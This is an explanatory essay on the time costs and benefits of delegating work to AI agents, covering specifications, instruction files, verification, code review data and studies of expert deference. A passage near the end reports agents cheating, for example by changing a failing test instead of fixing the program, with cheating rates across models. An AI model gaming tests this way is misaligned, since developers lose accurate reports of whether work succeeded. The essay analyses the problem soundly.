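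Under the break-even formula, each percentage point off the success rate loses you 1% of the time it would take to do the task yourself. If a full request takes an hour to write, cutting it to 42% of its length saves about 35 minutes. On GDPval's average task, which takes 404 minutes, the shorter request is worthwhile only if the success rate falls by less than about nine percentage points.

*AM-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on tasks with unclear or missing information, estimates that if agents received the information they asked for, their success rate would rise by about 15 percentage points when the goal was underspecified and 8 when the context was. On a task that takes two hours by hand, those gains would save an average of about 18 and 10 minutes, assuming that a failed attempt is no use as a draft. Supplying the information therefore saves time overall if it takes less than that.

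### How people instruct AI

Few studies have timed how long people spend on requests. In an early one, *Reading Between the Lines* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2022), 21 programmers did short tasks with GitHub Copilot and then labeled what they had been doing in recordings of their sessions. The instructions appeared as an image, so participants couldn't paste them as prompts. Checking suggestions took 22.4% of the time, more than any other activity, while writing new code took 14%. Copilot-specific activities took 51.5% of the time in total. Checking and editing suggestions accounted for 34.3 percentage points of that and waiting for another 4.2, which leaves at most 13% of the time for writing prompts, or about a minute and a half of an average 12-minute task.

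Prompts for autocomplete were often a single line, and programmers reworded them until they worked. One programmer asked for the position of the largest value in a table of correlations, got the value itself, and then asked for the two most correlated features.

People using an agent can hand over a whole task or split it into steps. In early 2025, Kumar and colleagues observed both approaches as developers used Cursor with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 33 real issues. Developers who handed over the whole issue used 7.0 prompts on average and succeeded 38% of the time, while those who split it into steps used 11.0 and succeeded 83% of the time. Dividing prompts by success rate gives roughly 18 prompts per solved issue for handing over the whole issue and 13 for splitting it up.

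This doesn't show that splitting was quicker. Kumar and colleagues didn't analyse how long activities took, because participants were thinking aloud. The developers who split issues up also read existing code more often. Developers chose their own approach, and one preferred to hand over whole issues when they were self-contained, which would make handing over whole issues look better than it is. The developers succeeded on 14 of the 22 issues where they told the agent something they knew about the project, and on 2 of the 7 where they didn't. These numbers are small. Newer agents can also take on much larger tasks, so the 38% is out of date.

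By late 2025, developers were still giving agents work in small pieces. Huang and colleagues recorded the longest prompt or plan that each of their 13 participants used. These ranged from 43 to 917 words, with a median of 189. The median was 225 words for the nine people working within their expertise and about 70 for the other four, which fits the idea that experts have more to explain. However, the longest was a plan that someone working on an unfamiliar task had made with an agent's help.

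Participants typically asked for about two steps per prompt. Two participants had plans of around 70 steps but never let the agent carry out more than six at once. Another edited the agent's code by hand to avoid "re-explaining everything later". Huang and colleagues also surveyed 99 developers, recruited largely from people interested in AI tools. Among developers who mentioned following a well-defined plan, 28 considered agents suitable for it and 2 did not. For work that needed knowledge of the business or field, 2 considered them suitable and 15 did not.

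### Letting the agent ask, or write the specification

An agent can take over part of this work by asking questions. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*, built 100 tasks from real software jobs on the freelance site Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. The agent received an incomplete request and could question a simulated client before it started coding. They ran two inexpensive models under four conditions and counted the tasks on which the finished software passed every test:

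| What the agent had to work with | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| The initial request only | 6% | 5% |
| Answers to questions it asked during coding | 26% | 13% |
| Answers to questions it asked before coding | 49% | 39% |
| The complete requirements | 75% | 71% |

Asking questions first raised GPT-5.6 Luna's score by 43 percentage points. On a job that would take a developer 40 hours, that equals about 17 hours of work, far more than a client would normally spend answering questions. But the agents stopped asking too soon. The nine models in the main comparison had, on average, fully learned only 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements when they began to code. GPT-6 Astra, the best of them, completed 67% of the tasks.

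Li and colleagues suggest that agents that asked questions while coding may have confused their earlier assumptions with the client's later answers. Microsoft's developers succeeded when they worked in steps, which seems to conflict with this, but they could see each piece of code and correct it without waiting for the agent to ask.

Real clients would also be harder to question, because they may still be deciding what they want. The simulated client was a model with a complete list of requirements. In the Upwork conversations behind the tasks, an average of 69% of the requirements missing from the initial request emerged in the first quarter of the conversation, and the rest came later. *Asking What Matters* (2026) points out that a question is useful only if the user can answer it and the answer affects the result. Agents also have to ask, and most set-ups in *AM-Bench* did so only about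 10% of the time.

Alternatively, the agent can write the specification and the person can review it. Developers call this spec-driven development when the specification comes before any code. In *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026) examined 266 public projects and found that a typical specification was 673 words long. Writing that many words at 20 a minute takes just over half an hour, while reading them at 200 a minute takes less than four minutes. The prompt asking for a specification can be very short. *Is This Code Mine?* (2026), a study of student projects, found 27 such prompts, with a median length of 120 words. The shortest was "you can write the spec".

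A drafted specification saves work only if the person reads it and notices what is wrong with it. Most users of these tools told Agarwal and colleagues that they read specifications only in part or had other agents review them. Those who read them closely sometimes discovered decisions they had not yet made. One asked of each draft, "is that what I want?" Many said that agents became more reliable but that planning and review took more effort, and they couldn't tell how much of the improvement came from better models. They usually skipped the specification for small tasks, where preparing one would use up too much of the time saved.

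### When a standing instruction file pays

Many developers keep general instructions in a file that the agent reads at the start of every task. Robbes and colleagues found about 110,000 files named CLAUDE.md and 37,500 named AGENTS.md on GitHub in October 2025. If the file takes F minutes to write and each task's own instructions take another s minutes, a developer who uses the file for N tasks spends an average of F/N + s minutes per task writing instructions.

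Suppose the file takes an hour to write and cuts the instructions for each task from 15 minutes to six. Each task then saves nine minutes, and the file has paid for itself by the seventh. But commands and conventions change. If it takes another 45 minutes a month to keep the file accurate, the result depends on how often people use it:

| Tasks per month | Upkeep per task | Net saving per task | Tasks needed to recover the first hour |
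|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 11.25 minutes | −2.25 minutes | Never |
| 10 | 4.5 minutes | 4.5 minutes | 14 |
| 20 | 2.25 minutes | 6.75 minutes | 9 |

Neglecting the file can waste more time than maintaining it takes. On tasks that take two hours by hand, an outdated line that lowers the success rate by 7.5 percentage points adds nine minutes per task, which cancels all the time the file saves. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) found real files that still directed agents to a location after developers had moved its contents. Agents tend to follow such lines. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (Abdo and Brom, 2026) cites a 320-run experiment in which 90.1% of choices made without a corrective instruction followed an outdated file rather than the existing code.

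Developers maintain these files. *Agent READMEs* (2025) counted more than 10,000 saved changes to them in the projects it studied. But *Everything but the Software* (2026) cites an analysis of 169 such changes in which 78 added instructions and only 23 removed any, so the files probably tend to grow. According to *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (2026), a file's main author does 89% to 96% of the work on it on average, depending on the format, so that person may lose time even when the team saves time overall.

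The evidence that instruction files help agents is weak. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026), Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues ran four agents on 138 tasks from 12 projects. Files written by the projects' developers raised the success rate by an average of 2.4%, which could easily be chance, and files written by AI did no better than no file. Instruction files also raised the cost of running the agents by more than 20% on average. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) likewise found no measurable gain in correctness in three Python projects, although one way of supplying the instructions reduced wasted test runs.

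These experiments don't settle whether the files save people time. A model wrote each of the 138 task descriptions while it could see the correct solution, so a standing file had little to add. Gloaguen and colleagues didn't test whether the file would let a person write a shorter description, which is the saving in the example above. They recommend including only what the agent can't find elsewhere in the project, such as an unusual convention, which would also leave less to keep up to date.

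### Is a complete specification as long as the work itself?

Programmers sometimes argue that a specification that settled every detail would be as long as the program, so writing it would save no work. This is roughly true of details that matter and that the AI can't infer. If a task involves 20 independent yes-or-no choices and only one combination is acceptable, the request has to convey 20 answers in some form. The touring band's stage plot is a little like this, since nobody could guess each musician's preferences.

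The argument fails when most choices don't matter or have an obvious answer. If only five of the 20 matter, the person needs to specify only those five. If the AI would guess each of the 20 correctly 90% of the time, the person needs to mention only the exceptions, about two on average.

But good guesses aren't enough when many details have to be right together. With no instructions, an AI that guesses each choice correctly 90% of the time would get all five choices right 59% of the time, and all 20 only 12% of the time. Li and colleagues saw the same effect when GPT-5.6 Luna worked from the initial request alone. It satisfied 37.5% of the individual requirements but completed only 6% of the tasks. The person also has to know which guesses will be wrong, or else write everything down.

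Gloaguen and colleagues used descriptions that averaged 212 words for code changes that averaged 119 lines, or fewer than two words per line. An adequate specification can therefore be much shorter than the work, though a person might not have written these descriptions as easily, because the model that wrote them could see from the solution which details needed explaining. In practice, specifications often include decisions about how to do the work. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that 77.6% of those in their sample describe how to build the software as well as what it should do. Some developers add this detail where they don't trust the agent to get it right.

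Examples can replace a lot of description. Last month's report shows an AI the layout, length and tone that a manager expects, though the AI may also copy accidental details. Delegating saves the most work when the goal is much shorter to state than the solution. A one-line theorem can need a book-length proof, and METR could ask participants in its 2026 pilot to make a program run faster without knowing how they would do it.

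A short goal works only if it includes everything the person cares about. An agent could make a program faster by turning it into code that nobody can maintain. To prevent that, a developer has to say what "maintainable" means for the project, and much of that may be tacit knowledge.

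## How much work is it to check the result?

Someone has to check the result for whatever the request left out. How long that takes depends mostly on whether there is a quick way to tell right from wrong. Finding the two prime numbers that multiply to make 8,633 can take two dozen divisions by hand, but checking that they are 89 and 97 takes one multiplication. Code with good tests is also quick to check. A developer might need a day to write a function that calculates sales tax, but a computer can compare its output with a thousand known answers in seconds.

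Some work has no quick way to check the result. Suppose an analyst asks an AI how much the average customer spent last year, and it answers $212. The AI may have counted refunded orders as sales, or dropped every customer whose record lacked a date, and the answer would still look plausible. To find out, the analyst has to go through the calculation step by step or repeat it, which could take about as long as doing it without AI. If it does, the AI saves no time even when its answer is right.

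Part of a check is often quick and the rest slow, as Lotz and Wenzel (2026) describe for literature searches in *Research with AI Agents*. An AI that searches the web seldom invents a source, and anyone can confirm in seconds that a paper exists. But in roughly a quarter to a half of the citations that current models produce, the paper doesn't support the claim, and someone has to read the paper to find that out, so ten minutes of searching can leave a researcher with 50 papers to read.

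Checking a sample saves time when errors are common. If an AI fills in 1,000 rows of a spreadsheet and gets 5% of them wrong, a person who checks 30 random rows has a 79% chance of finding at least one error. If only one row is wrong, the chance is 3%.

Laboratories test an instrument against reference standards and then trust it, so they don't have to check every result. Lotz and Wenzel think this can work for AI tools with a fixed job, such as analysing one type of image, but an agent gets a different task each time. The record of an agent's steps is usually too long for a person to read, and the agent's explanations don't reliably reflect how it reached its answer.

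### Knowing when to stop

Karen Feigh, a Georgia Tech engineer who studies how people work with automated systems, argues in *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (The Conversation, 2026) that it is less obvious when to stop checking than when to stop creating. A writer can usually tell when a report is good enough. Someone checking an AI's report doesn't know whether it contains an error, where it might be or what it would look like. If they find nothing, the report may be correct, or they may have looked in the wrong place.

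In principle, a person should keep checking for as long as another look saves more time, on average, than it takes. Suppose that 30% of an AI's reports contain a serious error, that each ten-minute read-through has a 50% chance of catching it, and that a missed error takes four hours to put right. For a reader who has found nothing so far, the next read-through is worth this much:

| Read-throughs so far | Chance that the report has an error | Average time saved by another ten minutes |
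|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 36 minutes |
| 1 | 18% | 21 minutes |
| 2 | 10% | 12 minutes |
| 3 | 5% | 6 minutes |

After three read-throughs, there is a 5% chance that an error remains, and a fourth isn't worth the time. If a missed error took 40 hours to fix, six read-throughs would be worthwhile.

People rarely know these numbers for a real task. A reader who checks twice tends to miss the same things both times, so the chance of an error probably falls more slowly than in the table. Feigh compares the problem to airport security, where screeners miss unusual threats more often than common ones because it is easy to conclude that rare threats aren't there. If the comparison holds, errors could become harder to catch as AI makes fewer of them. The person also has to correct any error they find and then check again.

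### Passing tests and being acceptable

Automated tests give a developer a stopping point, but they cover only what someone thought to test. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) measured how much they leave out. In SWE-bench Verified, an AI agent tries to fix 500 real problems from open-source Python projects, and a program runs tests on the new code. METR asked four maintainers from three of these projects to review 296 AI-written changes, most of which had passed the tests, and decide whether to accept them. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each change.

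METR also included 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted. The maintainers approved only 68% of them, although they rated the average one as about 90% of the way to acceptable. Whether a change is acceptable therefore depends partly on who checks it. To allow for this, METR divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so a model with 34% approval scores 50%.

Even after that adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower when judged by maintainers than on the tests. Some of the rejected code was wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Other changes broke something else in the project or didn't fix the original problem.

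Measuring success by accepted changes instead of passed tests can reverse a decision to delegate. Suppose the break-even success rate is 40%, and an agent passes the tests on 70% of a project's tasks. If the maintainers accept only half of the passing changes as they are, the actual success rate is 35%, and delegating wastes time unless the rejected changes are useful as drafts.

Many of the rejected changes were probably useful. The agents had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor would normally revise a change after feedback, and METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. The maintainers also worked under artificial conditions that could have affected their decisions. They couldn't run the project's automatic checks, and METR told them to ignore missing tests, which favored the AI. The changes were also small, with the human versions averaging about 17 lines.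 In METR's earlier comparison of 18 tasks, which also found working code that was unusable without changes, the human versions averaged more than 500 lines.

The newest model in the comparison was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, so the 50% figure is out of date. Maintainers' approval seemed to improve about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores. When METR counts only the models that were the best of their time, that difference is smaller and could easily be due to chance. Code quality did improve between some models, and better-written code accounted for most of Sonnet 4.5's advantage over Claude Opus 4.

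### Code review in firms that use agents

In a company, a colleague usually has to approve a developer's code, so a developer can save time by delegating to an agent while the colleague loses time checking what it wrote. Chen and Stratton (*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, 2026) looked for this effect in data from Jellyfish, a company whose software tracks the work of engineering teams. The August 2026 version of their paper covers 718 firms and about 300 million work events, such as code changes, completed tasks and meetings, from January 2021 to March 2026.

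Because the firms adopted AI tools at different times, late adopters can serve as a comparison for early ones. If one firm starts using agents in June 2025 and another in January 2026, the second can be used to estimate how the first would have changed without agents in the months between. This works only if the two would otherwise have changed in similar ways. Chen and Stratton consider that plausible because security checks, legal approval and small pilots take much longer at some firms than at others, for reasons that have little to do with growth. But a firm that expected a busy year might have hurried to adopt agents, and AI would then get credit for code that the firm would have written anyway.

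Chen and Stratton updated the paper on November 14 with data up to August 2026 from 655 firms. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) reports the new estimates. The August figures for review time and revisions come from *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code* (Developpez.com).

| Change after a firm adopts agents | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
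| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +36% |
| Review time | +49% | +56% |
| Comments from reviewers | More | +39% per change |
| Requests for revisions | Nearly doubled | Not given by Woodruff |
| Finished tasks | No clear change | +14%, borderline |

Finished tasks are ones whose code the firm has put into use. The August data ruled out an increase in finished tasks of more than 12%, so November's estimate of 13.7% is just outside the earlier range. Newer agents or the change in the set of firms may explain the difference. In both versions, finished work grew much less than code. By the November estimates, firms completed about 16% fewer tasks per pull request than before. Chen and Stratton used machine learning to predict how long each task should take and found no sign that tasks had grown, which could have explained the drop.

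Reviews could take longer because each one is more work or because reviewers have more of them to do. Woodruff reports an estimated 43% increase in firms' review labor. The number of pull requests rose 36%, so each one took only about 6% more work, which would make the volume of code the main problem. But reviewers also wrote 39% more comments per change, which suggests that the work per review grew by more than 6%. Some firms may also have tightened their rules, which would slow reviews even when the code is easy to check. One of the 21 engineers whom Chen and Stratton interviewed said their company began requiring senior staff to approve AI-written code after such code caused outages.

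The extra checking may have been worthwhile. Chen and Stratton found no significant change in bug reports per developer, and Woodruff concludes that reviewers were catching bad code and sending it back. After seeing the data, Woodruff withdrew an earlier claim that most teams would approve AI code without reading it properly. But firms that pay for software to track their engineers may be more careful than most, and a count of bug reports doesn't measure how serious the bugs were.

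Hiring more reviewers wouldn't quickly solve the problem, because 83% of reviews came from someone who already knew the code. Like the maintainers in METR's first trial, these reviewers probably rely on tacit knowledge that a new employee would take months to acquire. Using a simulation, Chen and Stratton estimate that software output would rise 58% by 2031 if review continued to improve at its current pace, and 341% if review sped up as fast as coding.

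Demirer and colleagues found a similar pattern among individual developers on GitHub. The gains from all three kinds of AI tool shrank from 180% for commits to 50% for projects and 30% for releases. The drop from commits to releases is somewhat exaggerated because, according to MIT Sloan, the researchers didn't calculate an effect on releases for autonomous agents. The 30% is better compared with the 140% increase in commits from autocomplete and interactive agents alone.

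They explain the drop with a model in which code is useful only in combination with human work at later stages. The important number is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for a lack of the other. They estimate it at 0.25, which is low. For a single stage in which code and human effort have equal weight, that gives:

output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

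Both inputs start at 1, so output does too. If the amount of code doubles while human effort stays the same, output rises by 21%. If code increases tenfold, output rises by just under 26%, and no amount of code can raise it by more than 26%. The equal weights are only illustrative, and the full model has several stages, but the example shows how a huge increase in code can lead to a small increase in finished software.

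This human effort also includes deciding what to build, combining the pieces and preparing a release. Some of the extra code may also have been worth little. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new apps had grown since mid-2025 in most of the four app marketplaces they studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased in any. More of the new apps attracted hardly any users. Faster review would not have helped those apps, so Chen and Stratton's data on review times are better evidence that checking holds software back.

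### Failures that are hard to see

GPT-5's failures on GDPval show how much the work of checking depends on the kind of mistake. Patwardhan and colleagues found that GPT-5 lost to human experts mainly because of formatting errors. More than half of the PDFs it made contained stray black squares, which anyone would notice at once. Prompting the model to check its files carefully eliminated the squares and raised its win rate by five percentage points. All the models they tested also sometimes invented data or miscalculated. A wrong number in a neat table takes much longer to find than a black square, and fixing the formatting removes a visible sign that the work may be careless.

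The worst mistakes may matter more than the checking time. Just under 2% of GPT-5's attempts were catastrophic failures, and if checks missed one in ten of those, roughly one task in 550 would end in an unnoticed catastrophe. If each took 100 hours to fix, that would add 11 minutes to the average task. At 1,000 hours each, it would add almost two hours, about as much as GDPval's average checking time. A more thorough check could then save time overall, even if it took twice as long.

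An agent can also cheat to produce a result that looks successful. If a developer asks it to make a failing test pass, it might change the test instead of fixing the program. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched a public *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

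These rates apply to Gray Swan's scenarios, and ordinary work may give agents more or less opportunity to cheat. Suppose two agents cheated at the highest and lowest of these rates, and that they always passed the tests when they cheated and half the time when they didn't. Out of 100 tasks, the agent that cheats more would pass the tests on about 81, but only 19 of those results would be genuine. The other agent would pass on about 50, nearly all of them genuine. A developer who relied on the tests would choose the agent that cheats more. A developer who knew about the cheating would have to read all 81 results to find the 19 genuine ones, which is work the tests were supposed to save.

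Developers can hide some tests from the agent or stop it from editing them. Lotz and Wenzel note that with automated testing, people must still decide what counts as correct, including whether a test that an agent wrote checks the right thing. Deciding this usually takes less time than reading all the code, but a mistake in a test can let the same fault through many times.

### A proof that a computer can check

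In mathematics, a computer can sometimes do almost all of the checking. In September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. This solved a problem that had carried a $1 million prize since 2000. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026).

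Human referees can take months to check a long proof. A proof checker, a program that reads proofs in a formal language, automatically checks each step and rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow from the axioms or from earlier steps. An agent therefore gains nothing by writing a persuasive but faulty argument, and the extra time needed to check a longer proof is mostly computer time.

People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches what they meant. A reader who overlooked the outside force would think that OpenAI had proved more than it had. Showing that infinite speeds can occur without any outside force took a separate proof. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released it in November with heavy use of AI, as Terence Tao reported in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (2026). A checker can verify both proofs, but not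 which result the reader had in mind. Definitions can also cause trouble. In Lean, a widely used proof checker, any number divided by zero is zero, so a statement that contains a fraction may cover cases that a mathematician would have excluded.

Reading the statement and its definitions still takes far less time than finding the proof, so R is tiny compared with H. The same method works for some software, but it is easy to leave something out of the statement. A developer might ask for a program that sorts a list, along with a proof that its output is always in order. A program that always returns an empty list would meet that requirement, because an empty list is in order. The developer also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

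## Do experts check the work they delegate?

An expert who accepts an AI's work unchecked saves more time than one who checks it, so careless delegation can look like a large speedup. By OpenAI's GDPval figures, a professional who handed in GPT-5's work unchecked would appear to be 90 times as fast as without AI, compared with 1.12 times for one who checked it, though graders judged most of GPT-5's work worse than a human expert's. Trials that grade the work can distinguish careless delegation from a real speedup, but only if the graders find the mistakes that the participants missed.

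Skipping checks can be a sensible choice. In *Anthropogenic Heat in Urban Climate Systems* (2026), climate researchers used AI to decide from titles and abstracts which papers belonged in their review. Verifying every decision would have used up most of the time they saved.

### Who makes the judgment calls

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (October 2026) describes a randomised trial that tested an assumption people who use agents often make, that the agent does the calculations while the expert still makes the important decisions. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, who report the trial in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, recruited 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that tries to establish what causes what. Each participant used Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8, to analyse data about a fictional farming cooperative. They had to estimate how much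 an advisory service had raised farms' productivity, then recommend either extending it to every farm or ending it.

The analysis involved five decisions with two defensible options each, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, sets out:

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Yield per unit of operating cost | Yield per hectare |
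| How to compare farms | Adjust for differences between them | Compare how they changed over time |
| Which farms to assess | All members | Only farms enrolled in the service |
| How to weight the farms | By production | Equally |
| What to recommend | End the service | Extend it |

For each participant and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favor. The agent's instructions were to argue for that option honestly, without misrepresenting the data, and to change its mind if the data clearly pointed the other way. The participants didn't know about the coin flip or the instructions.

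On the first four decisions, participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Among those who had already taken a side before the agent gave its view, 60% switched when the agent disagreed with them, according to the German trade publication KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026). When the agent agreed, the switching rate was 53 percentage points lower, or about 7%.

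The agent's view had less direct effect on the final recommendation. Participants were 17 percentage points more likely to recommend an option if the agent favored it, a difference that could be due to chance. But the earlier choices largely determined which recommendation the data supported. Using only the coin flips for the first four decisions, Herdağdelen and colleagues could predict 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% if they had always guessed the more common one. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the 86%.

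When the researchers asked for reasons afterward, 77% of participants repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. They may still have been aware of its influence, since someone asked to justify measuring yield per hectare will naturally explain why it is a good measure, not who suggested it. Participants also remembered most of their decisions accurately.

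Neither option was wrong, so the 86% measures deference rather than error. Researchers usually define over-reliance as accepting an AI's recommendation when it is wrong, which requires a right answer for comparison. Here, a participant with no strong preference could save some time by taking the agent's option and still produce a respectable analysis. On 39% of the decisions, participants neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

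The experts may also have had good reason to trust the agent. According to the Chinese news report *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (凤凰网, 2026), 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in their methods or code, compared with 6% of those done with AI. The median time also fell from 90 minutes to 65 with AI.

Still, a choice between two defensible methods can change the answer. Huntington-Klein and Pörtner (2025) had 146 research teams estimate the effect of the same policy from the same data. When the teams had few constraints, the middle half of their estimates spanned 3.1 percentage points. A spread that large would matter to the cooperative, whose board wanted a productivity gain of about 3% to 4% before extending the service. When independent teams disagree, readers can at least see this uncertainty. But when Herdağdelen and colleagues ran the agent without assigning it a preference, it chose the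 same five options in 91% of runs. Teams that all used it might agree only because none of them had questioned its defaults, and a reviewer looking only for mistakes would find nothing to correct.

The agent in this trial probably swayed participants more than an ordinary agent would sway experts in their own field. It had instructions to take a side, and it gave its view first on 77% of the decisions. Participants knew the statistical methods but were new to farming, and nearly a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. The trial used only one task, with synthetic data, and the researchers registered their plan after 17 people had started. However, neither research experience nor self-rated expertise reliably reduced the agent's influence.

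### A task with wrong answers

*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, also from October 2026, used a task where people could make real mistakes. Twenty professionals at a large technology company had 30 minutes to complete a data-science hiring test with an agent while thinking aloud. Five were data scientists, and the rest were designers, product managers and software engineers. The researchers classed eight of the 20 as experts, based on what they said about their data-science skills.

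The test was to build a model that predicts who will leave, but the data didn't record who had left, so participants had to make up a substitute. For example, they could count people as having left if their activity fell below some level. If the model then gets the same activity figures as input, it only has to rediscover that rule, so it will look extremely accurate but predict nothing useful. Data scientists call this label leakage. Of the 15 participants who built a model, 11 had this problem, including four experts, and none of the 11 noticed.

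Participants who delegated more got more done but scored lower on validity. Those who pasted the instructions into the agent and let it plan the work completed 82% of what the test required, on average, and earned 51% of the available points for validity. Those who explored the data first and divided up the task completed 18% and earned 65% for validity.

According to the paper's abstract, people who delegated more were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that they finished more. When the researchers split participants by how well they understood their own work, those who understood it better scored 62% for validity and the others 51%, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The graders also skipped validity questions about stages a participant never reached, so participants who reached fewer stages had fewer chances to lose points.

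Experts more often left the task unfinished so they could scrutinise the work. Only two of the eight experts finished a working program with sample results, compared with six of the 12 novices. The four people who challenged the agent's methods during review were all experts. But not all experts checked the work closely. One senior data scientist told the researchers, "I don't verify thousands of lines of code", handed the task to three subagents and ran out of time before reading the final result.

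Reading the output wasn't always an effective check either. Two designers who read along as the agent worked scored only 38% for validity, and one of them said, "I don't understand it". In a separate exercise without an agent, participants looked for errors in finished analyses. About 70% noticed that one analysis had wrongly excluded people who didn't use a certain tool. None noticed that a report explained what a negative correlation would mean even though the correlations in its results were practically zero, an error that readers could catch only by comparing the text with the numbers.

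People were also poor judges of their own involvement. Before the session, seven of the 12 novices reported keeping more control over their work with AI than they went on to keep, and none reported keeping less. Their answers described their usual work, so some of the gap may come from the unfamiliar task. Participants who trusted AI more at the start were more confident in their results at the end, though their work was no better. People could therefore overstate in surveys how much they check AI's work.

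The study covered only 20 people from one company, so it is better evidence of how checks fail than of how often they fail. The time limit also put anyone who worked carefully at a disadvantage. Some of the experts would presumably have finished if they had been given a full day.

### When it pays a worker not to check

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, use a mathematical model to prove that workers can have reason to skip checks without being careless or trusting AI too much. In the model, a worker who knows exactly how reliable the AI is can still do best by not checking its work, even though this leaves the employer worse off.

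The worker chooses d, the probability of delegating a task, and s, the effort put into checking, both between 0 and 1. A check catches an error with probability φ(s), which rises with effort but with diminishing returns. The cost of the check is C_v(s). If the worker finds an error, they redo the task by hand.

Let p_w be the chance that the worker does the task correctly, and p_a the chance that the AI does. The chance of a good result is then

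P = (1 − d)p_w + d[p_a + (1 − p_a)φ(s)p_w]

If doing the task by hand costs the worker C_w, and running the AI costs nothing, the expected cost is

C = (1 − d)C_w + d[C_v(s) + (1 − p_a)φ(s)C_w]

For a worker who always delegates and catches every error, this is the same as OpenAI's formula without the waiting time. The difference is that real checks miss things, and the worker decides how hard to look. If success is worth b to the worker and failure costs ℓ, the worker's utility, or overall benefit, is

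U = bP − ℓ(1 − P) − C

For any given s, both P and C change in a straight line as d changes, so U does too:

U = g + f(s)d

Here g is the worker's utility from doing everything by hand, and f(s) is the extra utility from delegating with checking effort s. If f(s) is positive, utility rises linearly with d, so the worker should delegate everything. If it is negative, they should delegate nothing. The best s may be zero, so the worker either does everything by hand, delegates everything with checks, or delegates everything without them. A slight change in the AI or the worker can turn f(s) from negative to positive and switch the worker from delegating nothing to delegating everything.

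This can hurt the employer, as the paper's illustrative numbers show. The worker gains 8 points from a success and loses 6 from a failure. The worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. Suppose the worker also loses 2 points by doing the task by hand. Doing it is then worth 8 × 0.75 − 6 × 0.25 − 2 = 2.5 points, while delegating it unchecked is worth 8 × 0.65 − 6 × 0.35 = 3.1.

The most thorough check possible costs 1 point. A worker who checks with effort s catches a share φ(s) = 1 − 1/(1 + 2αs) of errors, where α is the worker's skill at spotting them. At full effort (s = 1), a poor checker with α = 0.1 catches 17% of errors, while a good one with α = 1 catches 67%. The employer gains 14 points from a success, loses 12 from a failure and bears 30% of the worker's costs.

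| What the worker does | Chance of a good result | Worker's utility | Employer's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the task by hand | 75% | 2.5 | 6.9 |
| Delegates without checking | 65% | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| Delegates and checks at full effort (poor checker) | 69% | 2.6 | 5.7 |
| Delegates and checks at the best level for the worker (good checker) | 80% | 4.1 | 8.6 |

A full check takes 1 point from the poor checker and recovers only about half a point, so this worker does best by delegating without checking. That leaves the worker 0.6 points better off than doing the task by hand, and the employer 2 points worse off. The good checker catches enough errors for both to gain. Workers with α between about 0.17 and 0.38 do check, but they catch too few errors for the employer to do as well as it did without AI.

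A better AI can even make the employer worse off. If the AI succeeded only 60% of the time, the poor checker would do the task by hand, because that would be worth 2.5 points and delegating only 2.4. At 61%, delegating everything becomes worthwhile, and the employer's utility drops from 6.9 to 3.9. The AI has to succeed about 73% of the time for the employer's utility to return to 6.9.

The sudden switches depend partly on the assumption that all tasks are equally hard. In practice, a worker might delegate the easy ones and keep the rest. Huang and colleagues also show that if delegation becomes more burdensome the more a worker does it, some workers will delegate only part of the time. The researchers use illustrative numbers, so they show that a worker's rational choice can harm the employer, but not how common this is.

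They also fitted the model to one clinician's diagnoses of 38 chest X-rays. With AI, the clinician took 32% less time per case but matched the experts' diagnosis on 15 cases, compared with 17 without it. That two-case difference could easily be due to chance. The AI alone matched the experts on 14. If the model is right, the clinician spent most of the remaining time checking the AI's work but caught only about 9% of its errors.

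### Incentives, bias and fatigue

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestions even when there is good evidence against them. Unlike the rational worker in the model, a biased worker can lose by delegating. Suppose the poor checker believes the AI succeeds 65% of the time when the true rate is 55%. The worker delegates without checking, expecting 3.1 points, but gets 1.7, less than the 2.5 from doing the task by hand. The employer gets 2.3.

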